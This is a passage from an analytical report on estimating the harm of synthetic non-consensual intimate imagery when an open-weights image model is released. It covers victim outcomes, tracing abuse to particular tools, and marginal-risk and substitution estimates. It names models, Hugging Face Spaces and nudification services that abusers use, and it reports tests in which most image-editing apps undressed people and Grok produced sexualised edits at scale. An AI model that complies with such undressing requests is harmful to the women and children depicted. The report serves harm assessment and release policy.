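Hellevik, Haugen and Överlien (2025), in *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people*, reviewed 12 studies of people aged roughly 10 to 24. Ten of the studies were qualitative. Shock and fear came up in the most studies, followed by shame. Three studies reported that victims had changed schools, one that a victim had left a job, and one each reported post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts. These counts of studies don't show how many victims had each problem. Two of the studies dealt partly or wholly with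 receiving unsolicited pictures of men's genitals, which some recipients laughed off and which is a different experience from being the person in the picture. All 12 studies appeared between 2017 and 2022, too early to capture the effects of current image generators.

A developer would learn more from clinical thresholds, which are scores on a symptom questionnaire above which a clinician would suspect a disorder. Hellevik and colleagues write that many of the outcomes "align with clinical thresholds", but the two studies they cite are weak support. One is based on interviews with 17 people, and the other on a survey of 337 people and ten interviews. Forrester Fellowes, Kloess and Gladden (2026), in *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors*, reviewed 18 studies of child sexual abuse that involved technology. Several of the studies used established questionnaires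 for depression, anxiety and trauma. The reviewers found a high rate of mental health problems, but they could not give a single rate for image abuse because the questionnaires differed and the studies covered everything from online grooming to filmed assaults. The abuse itself also lacks a standard measure. Gewirtz-Meydan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, note that few validated tools exist for childhood experiences, and offer a scale that adds up the different forms a person has suffered.

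### Whether the abuse caused the distress

Researchers can link distress to abuse in two ways. They can ask victims how the abuse affected them, as Umbach and Colburn and their colleagues did, though people sometimes misjudge the causes of their own unhappiness. They can also compare victims with other people, but then they have to rule out other differences between the groups.

For *Links between image-based sexual abuse and mental health in childhood*, Mitchell, Colburn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,630 American social media users aged 18 to 28 about their lives before 18. Victims of image abuse had worse outcomes than non-victims, even after statistical adjustment for in-person sexual abuse and other childhood adversity. The published summary gives figures for minority groups. Among lesbian, gay, bisexual and other sexual-minority respondents, victims had 2.4 times the odds of a suicide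 attempt, 2.9 times the odds of self-injury and 3.9 times the odds of a drug overdose. Among transgender and other gender-minority respondents, victims had 3.1 times the odds of a suicide attempt.

An odds ratio of 2.4 means that victims had 2.4 times the odds of having attempted suicide, not that 2.4 times as many of them had. If 10% of non-victims had attempted suicide (an assumed figure), the ratio would imply that about 21% of victims had. The abuse would account for the extra 11 percentage points only if the adjustment had removed every other difference between the two groups.

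Hidden differences between victims and non-victims can make image abuse appear to cause suicide attempts even when it does not. Suppose, as an invented example, that image abuse has no effect on suicide attempts and that 30% of teenagers live with severe family conflict. Conflict raises their chance of becoming a victim from 10% to 30%, and their chance of attempting suicide from 5% to 20%. These teenagers then make up more than half of victims but only a quarter of non-victims. About 13% of victims and 9% of non-victims will have attempted suicide, an odds ratio of 1.6 without any causal effect. Mitchell and colleagues measured adversity to adjust for such differences, which makes their result much stronger evidence than an unadjusted one. However, they could not fully adjust for factors they had measured only roughly or not at all.

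The order of events is also unclear. Mitchell and colleagues asked about image abuse and suicide attempts before age 18, and some of the attempts may have come first. A lonely or depressed teenager may be easier to pressure into sending pictures. Most of the field has the same problem. In eight of the nine purely quantitative studies reviewed by Forrester Fellowes and colleagues, researchers questioned people only once.

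Research on violence between partners is further along. *Intimate Partner Violence and Subsequent Depression in Women* combined nine longitudinal studies, which follow people over time. Women who had suffered violence had 1.92 times the odds of later becoming depressed (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.86). This design establishes that the violence came before the depression, but hidden differences between the groups could still affect the result.

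Image abuse also tends to come with other abuse. In the ten-country survey, 13.9% of all respondents, or about six in ten victims, had experienced at least two types of image abuse. Almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners, and women were twice as likely as men to report that the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. If a violent ex-husband posts a fake image of a woman, much of her fear may come from the man himself. He would still be there if no image generator existed, so the harm that matters for a release decision is the part that the image adds.

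Finally, some studies may overrepresent the people who suffer most. Kim, Choi and Champion (2023), in *Technology-facilitated Sexual Violence in South Korea*, analysed posts on a website where women asked for help. The women wrote of quitting jobs, broken relationships and suicidal thoughts, but a woman whose trouble had passed would have had little reason to post. Two surveys, one American and one Canadian, suggest the size of this effect. Finkelhor, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Persisting Concerns About Image Exposure Among Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Exploitation*, used a panel that a polling firm had recruited from postal addresses across the United States. In 26% of the incidents, survivors of childhood image abuse were still somewhat or very concerned about who might see or learn of the pictures. An earlier Canadian survey recruited 150 survivors through support organisations,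 and about two-thirds of them were worried. The Canadian survivors were also older, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who took the severity of harm from a sample recruited through support organisations and the number of victims from a general survey could easily overstate total harm by a factor of two.

### From real images to synthetic ones

Few researchers, if any, have measured the mental health of victims of real images and victims of fakes in a way that allows a comparison. Others have collected opinions. Internet Matters' *The new face of digital abuse* (2024) covers what British children and parents think of nude deepfakes, including how deepfakes compare with real images. In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people said that deepfake nudes harm the person depicted. Such answers show that people take the abuse seriously, but most respondents have never been victims.

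Outsiders' judgements of harm can also be biased. Eaton et al. (2025) asked people in Australia, Britain and the United States to judge cases of deepfake abuse. Participants rated male victims as less harmed than female victims, and Black women as less harmed than Asian or white women. The gender difference matches what victims report about image abuse in general, but Flynn and colleagues attribute the racial difference to prejudice about who counts as a victim.

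The large surveys already include some victims of fakes. In the ten-country survey, 8.0% of respondents said that someone had altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way, but Umbach and colleagues report the harms for all five types of abuse together. The survey did ask which acts the most significant experience had involved, so researchers could use its data to compare people whose most significant experience involved a fake with those for whom it involved a real picture, at far less cost than a new survey.

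Until someone makes that comparison, the developer can only reason about the differences. A fake can depict people who have never taken an intimate picture and have no reason to expect one of themselves. It may be convincing or obviously false. The victim may never find out. One perpetrator whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had assumed that the pictures would never get back to the woman. If he was right, she suffered no distress, whatever wrong he did her. Victims of real images can also be unaware of them, but this is less likely when a partner has used the pictures to threaten or humiliate them.

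Some offenders use AI to make new material of children whom other people have already abused and filmed. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) argues that the known effects of circulating such images, including shame and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, are almost certain to continue when AI produces more of them. According to the same paper, it is not yet clear whether children with no earlier abuse react to a fake in a distinct way.

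The harm rates for real images are therefore a reasonable starting point for convincing fakes that the victim knows about, but they are less reliable for fakes that are crude or kept private. Nothing in the evidence supports the assumption that a fake does no harm because the body in it is not the victim's own, and the interviews contradict that assumption.

### Threats and lasting exposure

An image can do harm before anyone shares it. One woman in the Australian interviews described severe anxiety from the "constant potential" that someone would share a fake of her. Someone who threatened to share an intimate picture used to need one, or at least a victim who believed he had one. With a generator, he needs only an ordinary photograph, and he can carry out the threat even if the victim has never undressed in front of a camera.

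The main figures on threats come from victims of sextortion, the threat to expose sexual images. *UNH Research Finds Sextortion Takes Great Toll on Juvenile Victims* describes a survey by researchers at the University of New Hampshire and Thorn of more than 1,600 young victims recruited through Facebook advertisements. About half had been under 18 at the time. Hellevik and colleagues cite a sextortion study of 572 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in which as many as one in ten had moved to a new neighbourhood or town because of it. Moving is concrete and costly, so it is harder to exaggerate than a distress score. But people who answer an advertisement about sextortion have probably had worse experiences than most victims, and these cases date from before image generators.

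After someone posts a picture, the victim can rarely be sure that every copy is gone. Finkelhor and colleagues found that survivors' beliefs about whether their image was online were more strongly related to their continuing concern than anything else the study measured. Of those who knew that the image was in a public place online, 86% were still highly concerned, compared with 7% of those who believed it was not online. Survivors were about equally concerned whether the perpetrator had been an adult or another young person.

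Concern was mostly lower when more time had passed since the incident. Excluding images that survivors believed had never gone online, 73% were highly concerned up to three years after the incident and 29% after more than three years. But the figure was 89% for the eight incidents from 13 to 15 years earlier. Eight incidents are too few to establish that worry returns, though it might when people look for jobs or partners. The figures compare different survivors at different times since the abuse, so they don't measure how any one person's worry changed. In the interviews for *Understanding the prolonged impact of online sexual abuse occurring in childhood*, adults still linked problems with their mental health and relationships to images from their childhood.

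These results may understate lasting worry about fakes. Deleting a fake gives a victim less security than believing that the only copy of a real photograph is gone, because anyone with an ordinary picture of the victim can make another fake. Flynn and colleagues compare this worry to continuous traumatic stress, a concept psychologists developed for people living with political violence. It describes fear of a danger that is still present, unlike PTSD, which follows one that has passed.

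### People who are not depicted

A count of victims leaves out people who suffer because of a fake of someone else. Kim's mother, for example, received messages about the pictures of her daughter. Hellevik and colleagues describe a Danish study in which young people who had seen others pass on intimate images felt ashamed of having done nothing to stop it.

Many more people fear this abuse than experience it. Common Sense Media found that 67% of the teenagers it surveyed were worried about AI-generated sexual content, and Nation.Cymru reported that 60% of children in a British survey were worried about people using AI to make inappropriate images. The worry people report in a survey may be fleeting, but it is a more serious harm when it changes how they live. Victims in the Australian interviews left social media and group chats, stopped posting photographs except to close friends, and grew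 wary of new partners. People who have not been targeted can take the same precautions, but surveys of victims don't include them.

If only 1% of the adults in Model M's country (an assumed share) posted less or avoided public roles for fear of fakes, that would be 500,000 people, more than twice the number of new victims each year. Most would lose something minor, such as the pleasure of sharing holiday pictures, but a few might give up a career in politics or journalism. The developer should record this effect separately from harm to victims, because it depends on what people have heard about deepfakes in general. These people already fear the existing tools and may never learn that Model M has been released.

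### Severity and duration

A single average, such as "moderate distress for a year", would hide most of what the evidence contains. Around four in ten victims report little or no harm, a quarter or more report harm that lasts, and a small number have outcomes as serious as a suicide attempt. The developer should instead estimate how many victims fall into each of several groups, and for how long each group suffers. For the 200,000 new victims a year in Model M's country, the estimate might look like this:

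| Effect on the victim | Share of victims (assumed) | Victims a year | Duration (assumed) | Person-years of distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no distress | 40% | 80,000 | None | 0 |
| Distress that fades | 35% | 70,000 | 3 months | 17,500 |
| Persistent distress | 20% | 40,000 | 2 years | 80,000 |
| Severe and lasting harm | 5% | 10,000 | 10 years | 100,000 |
| Total | 100% | 200,000 | | 197,500 |

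The first row follows the adult surveys. The last two rows add up to 25%, close to the 26% and 29% from the American surveys about childhood abuse, which may be too high for adults. The durations and the split between those two rows are guesses, because nobody has followed a representative group of victims of synthetic images over time. A person-year here is one person suffering for one year, whether mildly or severely.

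The average is almost exactly one year per victim, although no group in the table suffers for one year. The 5% of victims with severe and lasting harm account for half of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on the group that researchers know least about. If the persistent group grew or shrank to offset the change, the total would fall to about 150,000 person-years if 2% of victims had severe and lasting harm, and rise to about 278,000 if 10% did.

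The uncertainty about severity multiplies the uncertainty about the number of victims. With 100,000 victims a year and the 2% share, the total is about 75,000 person-years. With 400,000 victims and the 10% share, it is about 555,000, more than seven times as much. These totals cover all synthetic NCII in the country, whatever tools the perpetrators used.

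## Finding out which tools the abuse comes from

The 200,000 yearly cases in Model M's country come from every kind of tool, including old face-swapping programs and chatbots that run on company servers. Model M is an image generator with open weights, so the developer has to estimate what fraction of the abuse people commit with that kind of tool. Nobody has directly measured this fraction, called the attribution share. Researchers have instead counted downloads, search results, website visits and requests, and a developer has to convert each of these counts into a number of victims before using it.

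### From pictures to victims

Suppose that people make *n* pictures a year with a given tool, that a fraction *a* of these are sexual pictures of real people who did not consent, and that perpetrators make an average of *k* such pictures of each victim. The number of people victimised with the tool is then

*v* = *n* × *a* / *k*

To get the attribution share of open image models, the developer adds up *v* for those models and divides by the total for all tools.

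Most studies estimate only *a*, the share of a tool's pictures that are abusive, or a rough stand-in for *n*, the number of pictures it produces. A tool can have a high *a* and still account for little of the abuse. Suppose a small open tool produces 10,000 pictures, of which 60% are abusive, and a popular hosted tool produces 10 million, of which 1% are abusive. The small tool would produce 6,000 abusive pictures and the hosted one 100,000.

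Downloads are a poor guide to *n*. Suppose 10,000 hobbyists download one model and half of them each make fakes of a different woman they know, which gives 5,000 victims. The operator of a nudification tool downloads another model once and uses it to serve a million customers. If one customer in five uploads a photograph of a new victim, that one download leads to 200,000 victims, 40 times as many as the 10,000 downloads.

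### Downloads of models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted derivative models published for making pictures of a particular real person. By December 2024, uploaders on Civitai had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity", and users had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs. One user had uploaded 975 of them.

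Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. Flux is a family of open image generators from Black Forest Labs. They dropped the least popular models and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. Of these, 2,083 were for depicting real people, and 96% of those depicted women.

It is unclear how many people used these models for sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" but only 0.2% as "nude". Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to understate sexual uses. Of the 2,083 hand-labelled models, 257 had names that suggested sexual content, mostly because the woman depicted performs in such content. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can use the platforms' data to count the abusive pictures.

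The 15 million downloads concern no more than about 34,000 people worldwide, because each model depicts one person, apart from a few models of groups. The number is probably far lower, since several uploaders will have chosen the same actress. Most of these people were well known, although uploaders tagged over 1,000 of the models with "Instagram" and one woman had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The private individuals who make up most of a survey sample are largely missing from these models. Someone who wants a fake of a colleague can use a nudification tool, which doesn't need a model of her, or can train a model and never publish it.

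Downloads are more useful for comparing base models. The hand-labelled Flux models of real people had 721,705 downloads on Civitai, against 759,049 for those built on Stable Diffusion, although Flux had been out for only five months and Stable Diffusion for more than two years. By December 2024, 44% of the Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. This suggests that users moved quickly to a better model and that estimates of a tool's share of the abuse can be out of date within months. But the nearly even split may partly come from the search method, because uploaders may put a base model's name in the title more often when it is new. The hand-labelled models also had only about a tenth as many downloads as the "Celebrity" models.

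Counts from one site can also mislead when users move to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users moved 5,000 models to Hugging Face after Civitai's ban. A researcher who watched only Civitai would have mistaken part of that move for a fall in use.

### Search results for ten video models

Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure which models people use for sexual content. They took ten families of open video generators, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They searched for each family's name in six Reddit groups, three for ordinary AI pictures and videos and three for sexual ones, and did similar searches on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. The table gives each family's share of the sexual results.

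| Model family | Sexual results on Reddit | Sexual models on Civitai and the archive | Sexual videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40% | 62% | 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% | 8% | Not counted |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% | 16% | 5% |
| LTX-Video | Under 1% | 6% | 1% |
| The other six | 8% | 9% | Under 1% |

A few models dominate on every measure, but their shares depend heavily on the measure used. Wan's share ranges from 40% to 94%. Stable Video Diffusion comes first on Reddit with 46% but has only 8% of the models on Civitai. The Reddit figures count discussion of a model, including complaints. Some search terms, such as "cosmos" and "mochi", are also ordinary words, so they will have brought in unrelated posts.

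Kamachee and colleagues also divided each model family's share of sexual results by its share of nonsexual results, and concluded that people use four families disproportionately for sexual content. For HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, this holds on only one of the three measures. On Reddit, LTX-Video had 11% of the nonsexual results and less than 0.5% of the sexual ones.

The analysis assumes that a model's use for sexual content in general is a fair guide to its use for abuse. Kamachee and colleagues made this assumption because searching for abusive material would have been legally and ethically risky. They acknowledge that some sexual videos are cartoons, but did not find that people used any of the ten models mainly for those. A more serious problem is that photorealistic sexual videos can also show people who do not exist. Suppose model A makes 80% of sexual videos and model B makes 20%,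 but 5% of A's and 20% of B's depict real people. Each would then account for half of the abuse, although A's share of sexual content is four times as large. A model that animates photographs well could easily be like B.

Kamachee and colleagues counted only these ten families, so the percentages in each column add up to 100% and do not measure what share of abusive videos comes from open models as a whole. The percentages also exclude videos that people make by animating the output of an image generator, which Kamachee and colleagues describe as a substantial fraction of AI videos online.

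For image generators, the same searches show how much use can vary within one developer's models. On Civitai, three sexual search terms returned at least 179,345 results for Stable Diffusion 1.x and 300,000 for the later SDXL, but only 128 for Stable Diffusion 2.x, whose developer had filtered adult content from the training data. These totals are rough because one picture can match all three terms and the site stops counting at 100,000 results per term. But the gap is far too large for counting errors to explain, so a developer should not assume that every open model contributes equally to the abuse.

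### What runs inside nudification tools

Nudification tools probably matter more for private victims than the models hobbyists download, because they serve people with no technical skill. Ding and Suresh counted nearly 200 nudifying programs. Kamachee and colleagues, citing Gibson and colleagues (2025) among others, write that dozens of apps let these people make a fake within minutes. They also cite Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, which counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to nudification apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026).

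Visitor numbers are closer to *n* than download counts are, but many visitors leave without uploading a photograph, and one person may try several sites. Visitor numbers also don't show which models the tools use. If an operator names a model, the claim might be false advertising.

Timing provides some indirect evidence. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the turning point to 2023, when general-purpose AI models made it easy to target any woman from a single photograph. This was soon after Stable Diffusion's release, and an operator who wants a model without its developer's checks has a reason to prefer open weights. However, some sites claim to have sold AI-generated nudes since 2018, which would mean they started with something else. They may have replaced it since, or kept it because customers were satisfied.

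Researchers could get better evidence by submitting the same artificial portraits of adults to many tools and comparing the results with the output of known models. They would need legal advice and have to pay some of the operators they were investigating. Police who seized an operator's servers could check directly which models it used.

### Requests to apps on Hugging Face

This link is unusually visible on Hugging Face because many of the apps there have public code. These small apps, called "Spaces", let users run a model in the browser without downloading anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for a European non-profit, examined them in three ways.

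On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for 14 tasks and used a language model to read the code of those that produced pictures or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers then identified the models behind the top nine results for image editing and asked each to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that hosted services such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests.

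For the third part, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, and recorded what people asked for during one week. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers used a second AI model to sort the remaining 1,081 requests, which were in 33 languages, and checked a subset of its decisions by hand.

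Sexual requests made up 73% of the total. Of these, 83% (about 655 requests, or 61% of the total) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. Recognisable people such as celebrities featured in only 3.6% of requests, a far smaller share than on Civitai, but the researchers could not tell how many of the other people pictured were real and how many were AI-generated.

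The study also found that 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor, or 4.9% of all requests. A follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), gives a slightly lower figure of "up to 4.5%".

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise nudity would attract more sexual requests. It could also be too high for ordinary image-editing Spaces. After an error message, people who wanted a nude may have retried more often than people who wanted to remove a background, and a reworded request would not count as a duplicate. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or network addresses, so the 1,081 requests could have come from 1,000 people or 100. People with innocent requests can also use Gemini or ChatGPT, so services that refuse nothing receive a higher proportion of sexual requests.

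The experiment gives a rough but high value of *a* for one kind of tool. It also suggests that sexual use is a better proxy for abuse when people edit photographs than when they make videos from a written description. It cannot give an attribution share, because nobody outside Hugging Face knows how many requests all its Spaces receive or how many people use other tools.

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the issue. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Margaret Hassan cited both statements in a letter to the company, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. She asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried such filtering or scanning, and how many Spaces it had removed.

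According to the project's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the researchers announced a prototype on 5 August that finds Spaces capable of undressing people. Testing an app once is much easier than checking every request to it, so the prototype does not refute the company's statement, but it could help with attribution. If Hugging Face ran such a test and published how often people used the Spaces that failed, researchers would have their first estimate of *n* for a large group of open models.

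### Grok

The Grok episode is the clearest evidence that a hosted model can be a large source of abuse. xAI hosted its image and video generator itself, so it could have checked every request. But it had deliberately allowed sexual video content, which most developers of hosted video generators do not allow.

In November 2025, just before the episode, Grok accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results in Kamachee and colleagues' Reddit sample. They report a ratio of sexual to ordinary results of 0.58 for Grok, well below the 1.39 for Wan. The 0.58 does not seem comparable with their ratios for the ten open models, where a value below 1 means that people use a model less for sexual content than its general popularity would suggest. They calculated those ratios by dividing percentages, whereas the 0.58 appears to come from dividing the number of sexual results by the number of ordinary ones. On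 the scale for the open models, Grok would score about 1.05, so its share of sexual results was roughly in line with its popularity. Wan scores well above Grok on either scale.

In late December, users began submitting huge numbers of photographs of women and girls to Grok's image-editing feature. Kamachee and colleagues cite three reports from early 2026, including one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and give a peak of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. The non-profit behind the Hugging Face study looked at what people used Grok for and reported in January that the majority use was undressing people without their consent. These findings do not conflict, since one is a volume and the other a proportion, but neither shows how many victims there were.

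Grok's figure of 7,751 sexualised images an hour is not comparable with the number of adults who become victims in Model M's country in a year. A full day at that rate would produce about 186,000 images, almost as many as there are victims, but the hourly figure is a peak, it covers the whole world, and "sexualised" can include pictures in which the person still wears something.

A rough conversion from images to victims might assume that Grok ran at half its peak rate for ten days, producing 930,000 images, and that 2% of them, or 18,600, showed adults in Model M's country. If each victim appeared in ten images, 1,860 people were affected, or about 1% of the yearly total. If each appeared in only one, 18,600 people were affected, or about 9%. Even this famous episode could therefore be a small or a substantial part of a year's abuse, depending on the number of images per victim, which none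 of the counts includes.

Grok's abuse was also easier for outsiders to count than most, because Grok posted the images in public replies on X. Nobody can count the images that a man makes at home with a downloaded model and keeps to himself, or those that customers make with a nudification tool. A developer who relied on published counts would therefore overestimate hosted tools' share of the abuse. One who relied on Civitai and Hugging Face would underestimate it, because Grok does not appear on either site.

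### Traces in pictures and seized computers

An abusive picture sometimes contains evidence of which tool made it. Some programs write the model's name into the image file, which is conclusive unless someone has altered it. But social networks usually strip out this information when someone uploads a picture, and a perpetrator can remove it too. Hosted services can add hidden watermarks to everything they produce. Researchers who searched a collection of abusive pictures for both kinds of mark would most often trace those made by careless users or with certain hosted services, and would be unable to trace many others.

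Forensic software can also look for statistical patterns that a particular generator leaves in its pictures. It is less reliable for compressed or edited pictures and for derivative models, which may leave different patterns. Researchers can correct for known error rates with the same formula as for mistaken survey answers. Suppose the software correctly identifies 80% of the pictures from open models but wrongly assigns 20% of other pictures to them. If it assigns 65% of a collection to open models, the true share is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 75%. The correction works only if the error rates hold for new tools. A bigger problem is that the collection contains only pictures that somebody found.

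Police can go further by examining a suspect's computer. Finding a downloaded model, a set of prompts and the finished pictures on one disk is about the strongest evidence possible in a single case. Kamachee and colleagues mention dozens of arrests in early 2025 linked to an international group of hundreds of members dedicated to AI-generated CSAM. But police choose cases by the seriousness of the crime and the chance of a conviction. People who make CSAM may also prefer to run models at home, where no company can report them, so the share of these cases involving locally run models would probably be too high an estimate for synthetic NCII of adults.

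Reports to the authorities have the opposite bias. Kamachee and colleagues note that reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Technology companies send most of these reports and see only what passes through their own services, so pictures that someone makes and keeps at home never appear in them.

### Asking perpetrators

Perpetrators know at least the name of the tool they used. Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten perpetrators, which is enough to learn about motives but far too few to estimate what share of the abuse comes from each tool.

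Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed people who make AI sexual content, many of whom would know exactly which models they run. Kamachee and colleagues cite this study when describing the online communities that adapted Stable Diffusion for sexual content. They also cite Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) on the ready-made settings and "bounties" (rewards for requested work) that such communities offer. Both studies concern people who actively make or commission AI sexual content. Someone who pays an app for one fake of a classmate doesn't need to join a community or offer a bounty.

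Bouchaud and Semenzin found posts on Hugging Face in which users rate undressing services on how well they preserve a person's face, how realistic the body looks and how much they cost. At least some perpetrators therefore choose their tools carefully, although a customer who picks a service from such a list still may not know what model it runs.

A survey could identify the tools better than interviews. In the three-country survey that Hedrih describes, about 230 people admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. If about 150 of them had made one, the researchers could have asked those people which app or program they used and estimated each kind of tool's share to within seven or eight percentage points. Panel bias and dishonest answers would add to that error. The answers, combined with tests of the most popular apps, would give a far better attribution share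 than any count of downloads.

### The share in Model M's country

This example assumes that half of the 200,000 yearly cases in Model M's country, or 100,000, come from open image models. The class includes general-purpose generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, whether perpetrators run them at home or a nudification tool runs them on its customers' behalf. It excludes older programs that can only swap faces, even when their code is public, because Model M does not resemble them. The total could break down like this:

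| Route to the fake | Cases a year (assumed) | Share that uses open image models (assumed) | Cases from open image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification tools | 140,000 | 60% | 84,000 |
| Models that perpetrators run themselves | 16,000 | 100% | 16,000 |
| Hosted general-purpose services | 30,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Face-swapping and other software | 14,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 200,000 | | 100,000 |

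The 60% in the first row affects the total most and has the least evidence behind it. If only 30% of the cases from nudification tools involved open image models, the total would fall to 58,000, or 29% of all cases. At 90%, it would rise to 142,000, or 71%. Doubling the number of cases from models that perpetrators run themselves, and subtracting the same number from hosted services, would add only 16,000 to the total. The developer should therefore repeat the later steps with attribution shares of 30% and 70%, and spend any research money on finding out which models the popular nudification tools run.

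If these cases are as severe on average as the rest, open image models account for about 99,000 of the 197,500 person-years of distress. Their average severity may differ somewhat, though. A perpetrator who trains a model on one woman's photographs may be more obsessive, and more dangerous to her, than a teenager who tries an app once, but he may also be more likely to keep the pictures to himself.

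## Estimating what one more release would change

Suppose that perpetrators in Model M's country used M for 20,000 of the 200,000 cases a year. M's attribution share would be 10%. The developer could not tell from this share how many people the release had harmed, because many of the perpetrators would have used Stable Diffusion, Flux or an older program if M had never come out.

Responsibility for past abuse is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the next release. Stability AI published the model used for much of the early abuse, but releasing another model of the same quality would probably change little today. A company whose models nobody has abused could add many victims with one release, if that model did something no other open model can do. The developer of M has to compare a future with M's weights in circulation to one without them, though a victim or a court may reasonably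 care more about who supplied the tool.

### The marginal risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
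3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps for two kinds of misuse. For synthetic NCII, the existing risk came from Photoshop and face-swapping software, including a Telegram bot that had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models added derivatives trained on one particular person, which took little skill to use. They concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" and that defences would be hard to build, since the models already ran on phones and laptops. They thought cracking down on derivatives made for abuse was more feasible than stopping the spread of the base models. They judged the marginal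 risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low as of early 2024, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

Kapoor and colleagues also rated seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, on how fully they covered the six steps. Only a 2023 study of CSAM by Thiel and colleagues covered all six. It found that less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of this material came from Stable Diffusion models. It also covered harms to children who had already been abused and to police work that older tools had not caused on the same scale. The rating means that the study's argument was complete, not that CSAM was the largest of the seven risks, and Kapoor and colleagues gave no verdict on CSAM themselves. For synthetic NCII, they rated Graphika's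 count of visitors to nudification services. That study was incomplete because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

The verdict on synthetic NCII is about open models as a class, compared with the tools that came before them. Model M would join that class four years after Stable Diffusion, so its developer cannot reuse the word "considerable" and has to repeat the steps, counting today's open models as part of the existing risk. The developer also has to choose what to compare open release with. If the alternative is a hosted version of M that would add 300 victims a year, and open release would add 2,000, publishing the weights accounts for 1,700 of them.

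### The substitution rate

The fourth step needs a number. The substitution rate is the fraction of abuse committed with a new model that perpetrators would have committed with another tool if its developer had not released it. It gives

added victims = cases made with the new model × (1 − substitution rate).

This example assumes that M is used in 20% of the 100,000 yearly cases that involve open image models, or 20,000 cases. If the substitution rate is 90%, 18,000 of the victims would have been victims anyway, and M adds 2,000 victims a year. At 99% it adds 200, and at 70% it adds 6,000.

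The substitution rate influences the result more than any other assumption. Raising the attribution share from 30% to 70% of all cases would increase the number of added victims from 1,200 to 2,800 at a 90% substitution rate, a little more than double. Lowering the substitution rate from 99% to 70% would multiply the number by 30. Small errors also matter when the rate is high, because a developer who assumes 99% when the true rate is 98% misses half of the added victims.

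The formula leaves out people who would have been victims even without M but are harmed more because of it. A perpetrator might use M to make a more convincing picture, or 50 pictures instead of five. The table adds this effect and assumes that M increases these victims' distress by 5% from the earlier estimate's average of about one person-year per victim.

| Substitution rate (assumed) | Added victims a year | Their person-years of distress | Victims who would have been victims anyway | Extra person-years if their distress is 5% worse | Total person-years |
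|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6,000 | 5,900 | 14,000 | 700 | 6,600 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 900 | 2,900 |
| 99% | 200 | 200 | 19,800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

At a substitution rate of 99%, five-sixths of the added harm falls on people who would have been victims even without M. A developer who is confident that perpetrators have plenty of other tools should therefore spend less effort on refining the estimate of that rate and more on finding out whether M's pictures are more realistic than those from other tools.

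Popularity alone is not enough to estimate the substitution rate, because Flux's quick rise among models of real people may only mean that users switched from Stable Diffusion. But total uploads also grew. Hawkins and colleagues found a substantial jump in new "Celebrity" models on Civitai in August 2024, the month of Flux's release. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024, compared with an average of about 1,300 a month since the site opened. Of the Flux derivatives the researchers labelled, 29% depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion derivatives.

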